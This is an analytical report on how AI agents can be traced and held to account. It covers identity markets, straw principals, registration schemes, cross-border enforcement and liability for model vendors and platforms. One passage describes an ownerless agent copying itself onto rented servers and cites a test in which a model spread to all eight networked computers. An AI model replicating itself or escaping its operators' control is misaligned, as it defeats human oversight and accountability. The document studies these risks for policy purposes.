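Letting established members sometimes cheat newcomers deters people from cheating and then starting again under a new name. Newcomers have to put up with this until they have a record of their own. A cheat who starts again has to go through it again, which cancels out the gain from cheating.

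In Friedman and Resnick's model, if a tenth of the members leave in each round, the average member stays for ten rounds and would earn 10 points with full cooperation. At that rate of turnover, established members have to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58 per cent of the time. An average newcomer loses about 1.05 points in the first round, wins back about half by cheating later newcomers, and leaves with about 9.5 points.

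Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than requiring dues from newcomers. Honest newcomers bear this burden because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats, so any rule that welcomed them would also welcome the cheats. Members of the model community never know when they will leave, but a real operator may be planning to, so the dues may have to be higher in practice.

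Newcomers to online trading already faced worse terms in 2001. New sellers on the auction site eBay might have to accept lower prices, and newcomers who traded playing cards by post had to send theirs first. A hotel could demand full payment in advance from an agent it had never dealt with. That protects the hotel, but it also gives an established travel company an advantage over an honest competitor that opened last week.

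### What a false identity costs

Many online services verify new users by sending a code to a phone number. In effect, they rely on phone companies to limit how many accounts one person can open. The limit is weak because businesses with large stocks of SIM cards openly sell completed phone verifications.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of a completed check in the year to July 2025: $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The figures come from an index described in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which tracks prices daily in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

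When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large seller and more than 90 per cent with another. Even at the 21 per cent rate, a buyer who paid $0.26 for every attempt would spend only $1.24 per verified account.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. Identity rules can therefore raise *k*, but a price of $4.93 would not deter an operator who makes $30 from each identity. The operator can often avoid paying that much by buying accounts in a cheaper country, because other Facebook users are unlikely to notice where someone opened an account.

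On WhatsApp and Telegram, where an account's phone number reveals its country, buyers have more reason to pay the local price. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. Most services that accept agents' credentials will probably resemble Facebook in giving buyers less reason to pay the local price. If a service accepts credentials from fifty issuers and treats them all alike, an abusive operator will go to whichever is cheapest and least careful.

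An identity in a company's name costs more. Findley, Nielson and Sharman explain in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that specialist firms can set up a shell company, which has a legal identity but no real business, within days or even hours, often for less than a few thousand dollars. International rules require these firms to obtain certified identity documents from their customers, so that the authorities can find a company's real owners.

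To find out whether the firms follow the rules, Findley and colleagues posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. Their book *Global Shell Games* describes how they sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries. Forty-eight per cent of the replies did not ask for certified identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identification at all.

The researchers also varied the emails at random to see what made firms more careful. Mentioning the international rules made no significant difference. When an email to an American firm mentioned that the US tax authority enforced the rules, the share of emails that led to an offer without an identity check fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. Outside the United States, offering to pay extra for confidentiality reduced the share of firms that asked for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent.

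Firms in tax havens were much stricter than firms in rich countries. Sharman (2014), in a blog post also called *Global Shell Games*, adds that a country's official compliance rating had almost no connection with how its firms behaved. A service deciding which issuers of agent credentials to trust could therefore send them false applications and see which issuers reject them. It should not rely on the issuers' written policies.

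The experiment measured replies to enquiries, not completed sales, and some firms may have asked for documents later. The emails are also more than ten years old, and firms may have become stricter since. But a later paper, *Anonymous shell companies* (2017), used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also reported that a substantial number were willing to break the rules.

### When tracing reaches the wrong person

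In December 2009, Thai forces seized a cargo plane carrying 35 tons of weapons from North Korea to Iran. Investigators traced the company that had hired the plane to its only director, a 28-year-old woman in New Zealand. According to Findley and colleagues, she had worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A firm that set up companies had been paying her $15 each time she signed documents, and she was the director of scores of companies without knowing what they did.

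A court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address, then quickly discharged her because she had known nothing about the other crimes. When Findley and colleagues published their book, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment. The investigators had followed the company's records correctly, but New Zealand law allowed the real owners to keep their names out of those records.

The cook was what the builders of China's agent registry call a *straw principal*, a real person whose identity hides someone else's. They expect agents to have straw principals too, because every earlier real-name system has produced a market in verified accounts. An operator could get another person to pass the face scan by paying, threatening or tricking them, or could steal their identity. The credential would be genuine and a trace would work as designed, but the trace would lead to a person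 who did not control the agent and probably could not pay for the damage.

Straw principals can be very cheap per agent. If a stranger pays Chen Yu $50 to scan her face once and register 500 agents, each agent costs the stranger 10 cents. Cancelling all her agents together is better than banning them one at a time, because the stranger then has to find another person and pay another $50. But if the stranger makes $30 from each agent before it is cancelled, each person recruited brings in $15,000.

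A straw principal also weakens the threat of damages. Suppose investigators can trace a harmful agent to Chen 95 per cent of the time, but can get from her to the stranger in only one in ten of those cases. The stranger then has a 9.5 per cent chance of being found. If Larkfield hid behind someone like Chen, monitoring would reduce its expected damages by only $479 a year instead of $4,788, so it would not pay $3,000 for the service.

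Finding the straw principal can still help an investigation. Chen may remember who recruited her, or a bank may have a record of the payment. But investigators have to gather this evidence by ordinary means, because the credential doesn't contain it.

### Agents without an owner

Some agents may have no living or identifiable owner. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes several ways this could happen. Someone might release an agent on purpose, or die while it was still running. A shell company might be its only legal owner. Or an agent might create other agents, which create more, until nobody can connect the last one to the person who started the first.

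In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays its own bills. Lopez wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet documented such a case but that no current technology would prevent one. Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute, which campaigns on this subject.

Researchers have demonstrated part of what such an agent would need to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave an openly available model access to a network of eight computers. The model spread to all eight in four of five trials. The researchers had made the computers trivial to break into, so the test shows that the model could get itself running on new machines but doesn't show whether it could get past real defences.

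A credential with an expiry date will at least lapse eventually if its owner dies or the company holding it closes. An issuer could make this more reliable by requiring a living person to confirm every three months that they are still responsible for the agent. But this would harm honest owners who miss the deadline. For example, an agent might stop paying the rent while its owner spends a month in hospital.

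The threat of a lawsuit can discourage owners from abandoning an agent, but it cannot influence an owner who no longer exists. The law could keep the last registered owner liable until the agent shuts down or someone else takes it over, much as former owners of oil wells have had to pay to clean them up. This would not help if the last owner was a straw principal.

Pearson considers, as a thought experiment rather than a recommendation, whether ownerless agents could instead hold their own money, which a court could take if they caused harm. This would work only if the agent had a lasting identity, valued money, and kept the money where a court could seize it. The algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose would not solve the problem, because it requires a human owner. An agent could also evade the rules by paying a person to open an account for it, and investigators would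 again find only a straw principal.

### One identity per person

Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier to solve the problem of identities that are easy to replace. An issuer checks each applicant's real identity and gives them only one identifier for each community, such as a marketplace or a group of forums. A cheat can still return without one, but the other members will refuse to cooperate. Honest newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment at first, because everyone can see that they are not returning cheats.

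The issuer does not have to know which identifier belongs to whom. In a *blind signature*, the applicant disguises a new public key before sending it to the issuer, which signs it without being able to read it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that contains carbon paper, so that the signature appears on the letter inside. The applicant then removes the disguise and has a valid signed key. The issuer might still guess whose key it is from who applied just before the key was first used, so applicants should wait a random length of time before using their keys.

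Ford and Strauss also argue that accountability usually fails online because people can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous. They propose handing out identifiers at social events, where organisers can make sure each attendee gets only one.

This would make bans much more effective, but if nobody can link an identifier to a person, nobody can sue its holder. An issuer that wants to support lawsuits has to record who holds each identifier, so its customers lose much of the privacy that blind signatures offer. An effective ban may be enough for an agent that posts on a forum, but when an agent moves money, victims will usually need the operator's name.

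Limiting each person to one identity can be hard on honest people. Someone a marketplace bans by mistake cannot start again under a new identity, and neither can someone whose key a thief has used. An issuer can replace a stolen key, but it then has to decide which reports of theft are true. People who cannot pass the identity check, or cannot travel to an event, get no identifier.

It also would not eliminate straw principals. Someone who never intends to run an agent loses very little by selling their only identifier, so the price could be closer to the cook's $15 than to what an identifier is worth to an active user.

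### Fees, deposits and waiting periods

An issuer could also make it harder to start again. To deter the fake reviewer, it might add a $30 fee, ask for a $30 deposit that it returns after six months of good behaviour, or make new agents wait 30 days before posting reviews. The table assumes that an honest newcomer needs one credential and pays 10 per cent a year to borrow money, while an abuser goes through 100 credentials.

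| Rule | Cost to the honest newcomer | Cost to the abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $30 | $3,000 |
| Deposit | $1.50 | $3,000 |
| Waiting period | 30 days without reviews | 30 days of planning ahead |

The deposit is by far the best of the three here. It deters the abuser as much as the fee does, at a twentieth of the cost to the honest newcomer. It only has to exceed what the operator gains from abuse, which may be far less than the harm that a bond for damages would have to cover. But someone has to decide who loses their deposit. If the issuer wrongly kept 2 per cent of honest operators' deposits, their average cost would rise from $1.50 to $2.10, and those affected would lose the full $30. A fee doesn't require anyone to judge behaviour, which Friedman and Resnick see as its advantage.

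Fees and deposits exclude people with little money. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times as much to poor members as to wealthy ones, so a fee high enough to deter the wealthy from cheating would cost the poor more than they could gain from joining. An issuer can reduce this problem by requiring larger fees or deposits only for agents that can do more. A $5,000 deposit would cost an honest operator about $250 for six months, which is reasonable for an agent that handles large payments but excessive for one that reviews restaurants.

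Waiting periods look fairer because everyone has the same amount of time, but an abuser can buy 100 credentials today and use them next month. Friedman and Resnick also point out that slow starts waste more than dues do. An established member who takes advantage of a newcomer at least gains something, whereas nobody gains from a newcomer's lost month.

A low starting limit works better than a waiting period. A fraudulent agent that could post only one review a day at first would earn very little before the issuer caught it. An honest agent could start work immediately, but a new business would struggle to serve large customers until the limit rose.

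### Penalties for lending an identity

A law could make people liable for harm done by agents they register for someone else. If Chen faced a 30 per cent chance of having to pay $1,000, she would want about $350 from the stranger instead of $50. This assumes she knows about the risk and has $1,000 to lose. Recruiters would look for people who did not know about the risk or were desperate for money, as the cook's employers may have done.

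The law would also have to distinguish Chen from people who have done nothing wrong. A daughter might register an agent for her elderly father, or a volunteer might register one for a tennis club. They could avoid liability by recording who controls the agent, but many would not know they had to. A victim of identity theft might have to prove that someone else had used their face or documents.

The punishment should be lighter for anyone who helps investigators find the recruiter. This raises the chance of punishing the person who actually controlled the agents, and the recruiter has to worry that anyone they pay might later give evidence.

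### Refusing unregistered agents

None of these remedies affects an agent that never had a credential. Its operator has no credential to replace and no standing to lose, so abuse is profitable whenever it brings in any money. Services can reduce that income by refusing to deal with agents without credentials.

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which every agent that does anything of consequence would be registered to a legal person. They compare this to registering companies, cars and ships, which identifies someone who is answerable, though it does not prevent every accident. A service would check that an agent is registered before dealing with it. A sub-agent would need a credential derived from its parent's.

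A business could adopt this rule on its own, and each one that did would give operators another reason to register. An ownerless agent that copied itself onto new machines would have fewer places to sell its work or buy computing power. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that registration would not stop such an agent from breaking into those machines. They want governments to require registration early, because an agent that registers late has no record of who authorised its earlier actions.

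Governments could also reward registration. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach to give some legal protection to operators who register their agents in more detail. This might attract careful operators who would otherwise expect registration only to make them easier to sue.

Pearson's main objection is that refusing unregistered agents would mostly catch those that were already fairly law-abiding. Others could use stolen credentials, privately owned computers, or suppliers that ignore the rule. If the services that provided 80 per cent of the fake reviewer's income refused unregistered agents, its income per attempt would fall from $30 to $6, but it would still make a profit because it would have no credential to buy. Refusal would deter it only if the remaining services also caught it quickly, or if running the agent cost more than $6 per attempt.

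Pearson discusses a stronger version in which anyone who deals with an unregistered agent becomes liable for what it does. A large bank could afford to check every agent, but a small online shop might refuse all agents, including registered ones. That would hurt customers who depend on agents, such as blind people who use them to shop.

Even the milder rule burdens people with good reasons to avoid registration, such as a whistleblower whose agent sends documents to a newspaper, or a student trying out an agent for an afternoon. Services that handle payments or let agents change other people's records have the strongest case for refusing unregistered agents, because a single abuse there can be worth thousands of dollars. A library has little reason to demand a credential from an agent that is checking its opening hours.

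## Operators in another country

A service can refuse an agent wherever its operator lives, but a lawsuit is much harder to pursue across a border. Suppose Larkfield operates from a country where a court could reach it in only 10 per cent of cases, instead of the 90 per cent in the original example. With the credential, π is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.067, and monitoring saves the company about $532 a year. Monitoring still costs $3,000, so Larkfield does not buy it.

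Better tracing would barely change this. Monitoring would save Larkfield $112 a year without the credential, and only $560 even if every supplier could trace the company. With the credential, monitoring would be worth buying only if a court could reach Larkfield at least 56 per cent of the time.

### From a lawsuit to a foreign bank account

A supplier that sues a foreign operator has to get through four steps. The chances in the table are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have.

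| Step | Main legal instruments | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A court accepts that it has jurisdiction | National law, or EU rules between member states | 0.8 |
| Evidence arrives from abroad | Production orders and mutual legal assistance for crimes, the 1970 Hague Evidence Convention for lawsuits | 0.6 |
| A court where the operator keeps its assets recognises the judgment | The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, or national law | 0.4 |
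| The authorities there act on it | Court officers, police, extradition treaties | 0.5 |

Together these give a chance of about 0.1, although none of the steps is hopeless by itself.

A court has jurisdiction over a foreign defendant only if the case has enough connection with the court's territory. If both parties are in the EU, the supplier can usually sue in the country where the damage occurred. American courts focus more on what the defendant did. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a state's courts do not gain power over a defendant merely because the defendant injured someone with ties to the state. The defendant must have their own link with the state. Larkfield could argue that it has no link with Ohio, because it only asked for the cheapest parts and the agent chose to visit an Ohio supplier's website. It is unclear whether courts will treat an agent's choice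 as its operator's.

Larkfield might also ignore the lawsuit. The court could then rule against it by default, but the supplier would later have to prove to a foreign court that Larkfield had received proper notice. A credential could help prove this if it included an address where the operator had agreed to accept legal documents.

Investigators may need records from a foreign hosting company or model vendor. The traditional method is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect the evidence. This takes ten months on average, according to the European Commission's *E-evidence*. A European Investigation Order, which works between most EU countries, can take up to 120 days. A new European Production Order goes directly to the service provider, which must respond within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

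The new orders have been available since 18 August 2026, the date eucrim gives for the regulation behind them. They also apply to American providers that offer services in the EU, through the addressee each must name there (HaystackID, *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*). They clearly cover hosting companies, but it is less clear whether they cover every model vendor, because the regulation covers services that carry communications or store data for their users. Many governments were late in preparing. In March the Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported fully adopting the accompanying directive (ComplexDiscovery, *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August*, 2026).

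Delay remains the main complaint about requests to countries outside the EU. In a survey covering 2024 for Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), 73 per cent of judges and prosecutors named slow procedures among their three main problems with mutual legal assistance from non-EU countries, compared with 38 per cent for requests within the EU. A third complained that foreign providers kept data too briefly or not at all. If a model vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, investigators whose request takes ten months will get nothing unless someone has already ordered the vendor to preserve them. Within the EU, a preservation order lasts 60 days, and investigators can extend it by 30.

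These instruments are for criminal investigations, so they do not directly help a supplier suing for damages. A supplier can request evidence under the 1970 Hague Evidence Convention. It can also ask a US federal court to order a company in the court's district to hand over evidence for a foreign lawsuit, which is useful because many large model vendors are American.

EU countries enforce one another's judgments almost automatically. Elsewhere, the most ambitious treaty on enforcing foreign judgments is the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which Britain reproduces in *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* (2024). A court applying the treaty cannot reconsider whether the original decision was right, but the treaty is poorly suited to cases of harm by AI agents.

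For claims between strangers, the treaty covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, which probably excludes a corrupted ordering system. The act that directly caused the harm must also have occurred in the country that gave the judgment, and Larkfield would argue that it acted in its own country. The treaty also excludes defamation and privacy claims, so it would not help someone in Shambaugh's position or patients whose hospital records an agent had published.

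The treaty also makes multiplying damages less effective as a way to make up for harms that nobody traces. A court may refuse to enforce any part of an award that exceeds the actual loss, so it could enforce only $200,000 of the $1.59 million award in the earlier example. Temporary orders, such as one freezing Larkfield's bank account, don't count as judgments under the treaty, so Larkfield could empty the account during the case unless national law offered another way to freeze it.

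Few of the countries that matter most for AI have joined the convention. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the EU (without Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra as bound. The United States and Russia have signed but not ratified, and China is not listed. A supplier can still seek enforcement under national law. American courts enforce many foreign money judgments under such law, although a 2010 federal statute restricts them from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech.

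Businesses that have a contract with the operator are in a better position. The 2019 treaty covers many judgments from a court that the parties chose in writing, and a 2005 treaty covers agreements that give one court exclusive power. According to HCCH (2026), the organisation behind both treaties, 38 states and the EU had joined the 2005 treaty by March. A hotel could therefore require foreign companies to accept its local courts before their agents book rooms, and the credential could record their acceptance. The supplier in the Larkfield example had no contract, so it would not benefit from such an arrangement.

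Even a treaty that favors enforcement lets a court in the operator's home state refuse a foreign judgment that conflicts with that state's public policy, security or sovereignty. A government that wants to protect a local company can often argue that one of these grounds applies. Criminal cases depend even more on the home state's cooperation, because many countries do not extradite their own citizens and their police may not give priority to a victim abroad.

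### Why a credential may not be accepted abroad

A digital signature is as easy to check abroad as at home, but the identity behind it may be harder to obtain. Suppose Chen Yu's agent books a room in Lyon. If the hotel knows the Chinese registry's public key, it can confirm that a verified person stands behind the agent. But a French court can't order the State Information Center or the Ministry of Public Security to reveal who that person is. If the agent causes damage, the hotel can use the credential to identify Chen only if the Chinese authorities choose to help.

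*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a paper by the registry's builders, compares using a Chinese agent identity in Europe to using a Chinese national ID card as a travel document. They say that no mutual recognition agreements exist for agent identities, and they predict that the agent economy will split between countries where courts restrain the government and countries where they do not. They argue that a country with independent courts must refuse a tracing request from a country without them unless the request meets the first country's standards. Otherwise, a foreign police force could use the tracing system to identify a dissident's agent. If neither country will reliably trace agents for the other, businesses in each will have little reason to trust the other's credentials.

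The argument about what courts should do is sound, but the prediction about what businesses will do is less certain, because a hotel can accept a foreign agent without expecting to sue anyone. It could take full payment in advance, as it might from any new customer, and use the credential to recognise a returning agent. A split is more likely for loans, large purchases on credit and other dealings where one side must trust the other for months.

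The builders say that the pattern of future recognition agreements will confirm or refute their prediction. This would be a weak test, because countries may fail to recognise one another's credentials for other reasons. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the AI rules of the EU, the United States and China as fundamentally incompatible. If American and European credentials did not work together, incompatible regulations would explain this better than the quality of the courts. An agreement between countries with very different courts would be better evidence against the prediction.

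The EU is trying to make business identities work across its internal borders. In November 2025 the Commission proposed European Business Wallets, software that a company could use to prove its identity, sign documents and receive official notices in any member state. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would also let the company record who may act for it. The draft mentions employees and other authorised people or companies, but not AI agents. Member states want a final agreement before the end of 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets* (2026).

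These wallets could later be extended to agents. WE BUILD, a consortium of nearly 200 partners that includes EU governments, wants the EU to base agent identity on them and on the wallets it is introducing for individuals. Biometric Update's *EU can rein in AI agents with EUDI wallets and business wallets* reports that the group also favours pilot projects before regulation. Such a credential would be especially useful inside the EU, because a Spanish supplier that traced an agent to a Polish company could also get evidence and enforce a judgment in Poland. It would be less useful outside the EU, where that legal system does not apply. The draft provides for the Commission to assess business wallets from other countries, but approving one would not oblige a foreign court to enforce an EU judgment.

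### What naming a state-backed operator achieves

A government that runs harmful agents, or protects the people who do, has no reason to help a foreign court punish the operators. The court then has almost no power over them, and a victim who learns an operator's name from a credential can do little except publish it.

The United States has tried to hold human hackers in another country accountable. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese army officers with breaking into American companies, but none of them has stood trial. Chinese intrusions into American companies seem to have declined for a while afterwards. But the United States had also threatened sanctions, and in 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking, so the indictment may be only partly responsible. The decline did not last, and Kurtz and Krawiecka name several state-backed groups, including Silk Typhoon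 and Salt Typhoon, that have since exploited the passwords and keys that software uses to log in.

Naming a hacker makes travel risky for that person, warns other potential victims, and gives governments a public reason for sanctions. But it can make an arrest less likely, because someone who knows about the charges will avoid countries that might extradite them. American prosecutors kept their charges against Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, secret until after Belgian police had arrested him in 2018. A US court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison, but he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

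Credentials would add little accountability for operators in another country. A state can issue genuine credentials to people who do not exist, and its agents can log in with stolen keys.

Private companies can sometimes do more. Chocron and colleagues mention an espionage campaign in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets. Anthropic banned the accounts involved without needing a treaty or China's cooperation.

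### When to make intermediaries liable

A *gatekeeper* is a firm that an operator depends on and that can refuse to serve it. If the operator is out of reach but the gatekeeper is not, a government can make the gatekeeper pay for harm it should have prevented. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, described this as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Kraakman argued that it is likely to succeed only under four conditions:

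1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers do not already have enough reason to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Foreign operators often meet the first condition, judging by the $532 figure. A solvent operator in the victim's own country usually does not, so there is less reason to involve its model vendor. The second condition is probably also met when an agent harms strangers, because the vendor keeps the customer's fees and does not pay for the damage, though it may suffer some bad publicity.

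The last two conditions depend on the type of gatekeeper.

| Gatekeeper | What it can refuse | What it can observe | How an operator can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Use of its model | The agent's prompts and the model's replies | Switch vendors, or download a model |
| Hosting company | Computing power | The account, payments and network traffic | Rent elsewhere, or buy a computer |
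| Platform | Access to its site and users | What the agent does on the site | Open a new account, or use another site |

Model vendors have the strongest position, because even malicious operators want the most capable models. But a vendor does not see what the agent's other software does with the model's replies. A request to update a database looks much the same to the vendor whether the database belongs to Larkfield or to a supplier.

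The threat of losing the model could replace the threat of damages if the vendor cut off any customer whose agent caused an accident that was traced to the customer. Larkfield, with its 0.95 chance of being traced, would buy monitoring for this reason alone if losing the model would cost it about $79,000. But if it could switch to an equally good vendor for $2,000, the threat would justify spending only $76 a year on monitoring. Vendors could prevent such switching by sharing a list of banned customers, though a company listed by mistake would then lose access to all of their models.

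It would be simpler for the vendor to require monitoring before it serves Larkfield. Nobody would have to trace an accident, and the vendor can check the precaution. A law could encourage this by making vendors liable only if they failed to require reasonable precautions from customers whom victims could not sue.

An AI cannot run without computing power, as Arbel and colleagues point out, but hosting companies have limited power as gatekeepers because operators can choose among many of them. An operator that uses a vendor's model also needs only an ordinary computer for the rest of its agent. Hosts matter more when an operator wants to run a large model itself and has to rent specialised chips.

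Platforms are best placed to notice harm on their own sites. A booking platform can see forty reservations and forty cancellations without reading anyone's prompts, and it can restrict new accounts. But it can't protect a supplier whose ordering system is on a different site.

American law limits the liability of some of these firms. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from most claims over content that other people provide. It would probably protect a site that hosted a defamatory post by an agent. It does not protect a company that helped create the content, so a model vendor might be easier to sue than the site where the text appeared. However, *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that the statute's application to generative AI remains contested.

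Some proposals would give vendors more protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would shield developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims when users misuse their models. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of the models, and one version of the shield would not apply to property damage of $500 million or more. The shield would give developers a reason to join. But if the user was abroad and beyond the reach of the courts, a victim of a smaller harm would have nobody to sue, so the scheme would need strict rules about which customers its members could serve.

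### Local representatives and importers

Governments can also require foreign firms to designate a local office or representative before doing business in their country. The EU's new rules on electronic evidence require service providers to designate an office or a representative in the EU that can receive orders. Its Digital Services Act has a similar requirement for online intermediaries, and authorities can hold the representative liable if the intermediary breaks the act's rules. The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, but exempts many developers of open-source models.

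The Product Liability Directive goes further by giving victims another party to claim damages from. If a defective agent comes from a developer outside the EU, the victim can sue the company that imported it or the developer's authorised representative. If there is neither, a distributor can become liable if it does not name its supplier, or another responsible company in the EU, within a month of the victim's request. These rules work well for a physical product such as a robot, but less well for an agent that a customer downloads directly from a foreign website, because there may be no importer or distributor to sue.

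All these rules apply to companies that supply something, so they would not cover Larkfield, which only uses an agent. A service could instead accept foreign operators' credentials only if they named a local guarantor, such as an insurer, that had agreed to pay claims. A representative that only accepts letters would not be enough. If suppliers could claim up to $200,000 from Larkfield's guarantor as easily as from a local company, monitoring would reduce the expected claims by about $4,788 a year. A guarantor that could check for monitoring would pass that saving on to Larkfield, which would then buy the monitoring.

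A large company could easily arrange a guarantor, but a student in Kenya who had written a useful agent might not find one. Services should therefore require guarantors only for agents that can cause expensive damage.

### Over-blocking and self-hosted models

A gatekeeper that is liable for its customers' accidents will drive away some good customers. Suppose a vendor has to pay for all the damage that foreign customers' agents do. Half of these customers monitor their agents and cause an average of $2,000 of damage a year each, while the other half do not and cause $10,000. If the vendor cannot tell them apart, it has to charge each one an extra $6,000 a year. A careful operator whose agent earns $8,000 a year would pay this charge plus $3,000 for monitoring and lose $1,000, so it would shut the agent down. Yet the agent earned $3,000 a year more than the combined cost of its monitoring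 and the damage it caused.

The vendor might prefer not to serve some countries. It may have to pay $200,000 if it accepts a dangerous customer, but it loses only the customer's fees if it refuses a safe one. This gives it a reason to refuse anyone who looks unusual, including safe customers who live where courts are unreliable.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes making platforms responsible for arbitrarily excluding certified agents and requiring them to record technical reasons whenever they reject or suspend one. The paper also says that platforms might use security as a pretext for blocking agents that compete with their own products. Written reasons would help a wrongly rejected operator appeal, but a foreign operator would have to appeal in the platform's country and would face the same obstacles as a victim suing abroad.

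Strict gatekeepers can also drive operators to models that they download and run themselves. Hugging Face's staff did this within days of the July intrusion, so a determined criminal could presumably do the same. They would usually get a less capable model and have to pay for the computers to run it. This may be a serious disadvantage for complex attacks, but a weaker model is probably good enough for spam and fake reviews.

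When an operator leaves a vendor, investigators lose the vendor's logs, which may have been the best way to trace the agent. A vendor that suspects carelessness should therefore usually start with a warning or tighter limits, so that it can still monitor the customer. If an agent is breaking into a hospital, the vendor should cut it off immediately and preserve the logs.
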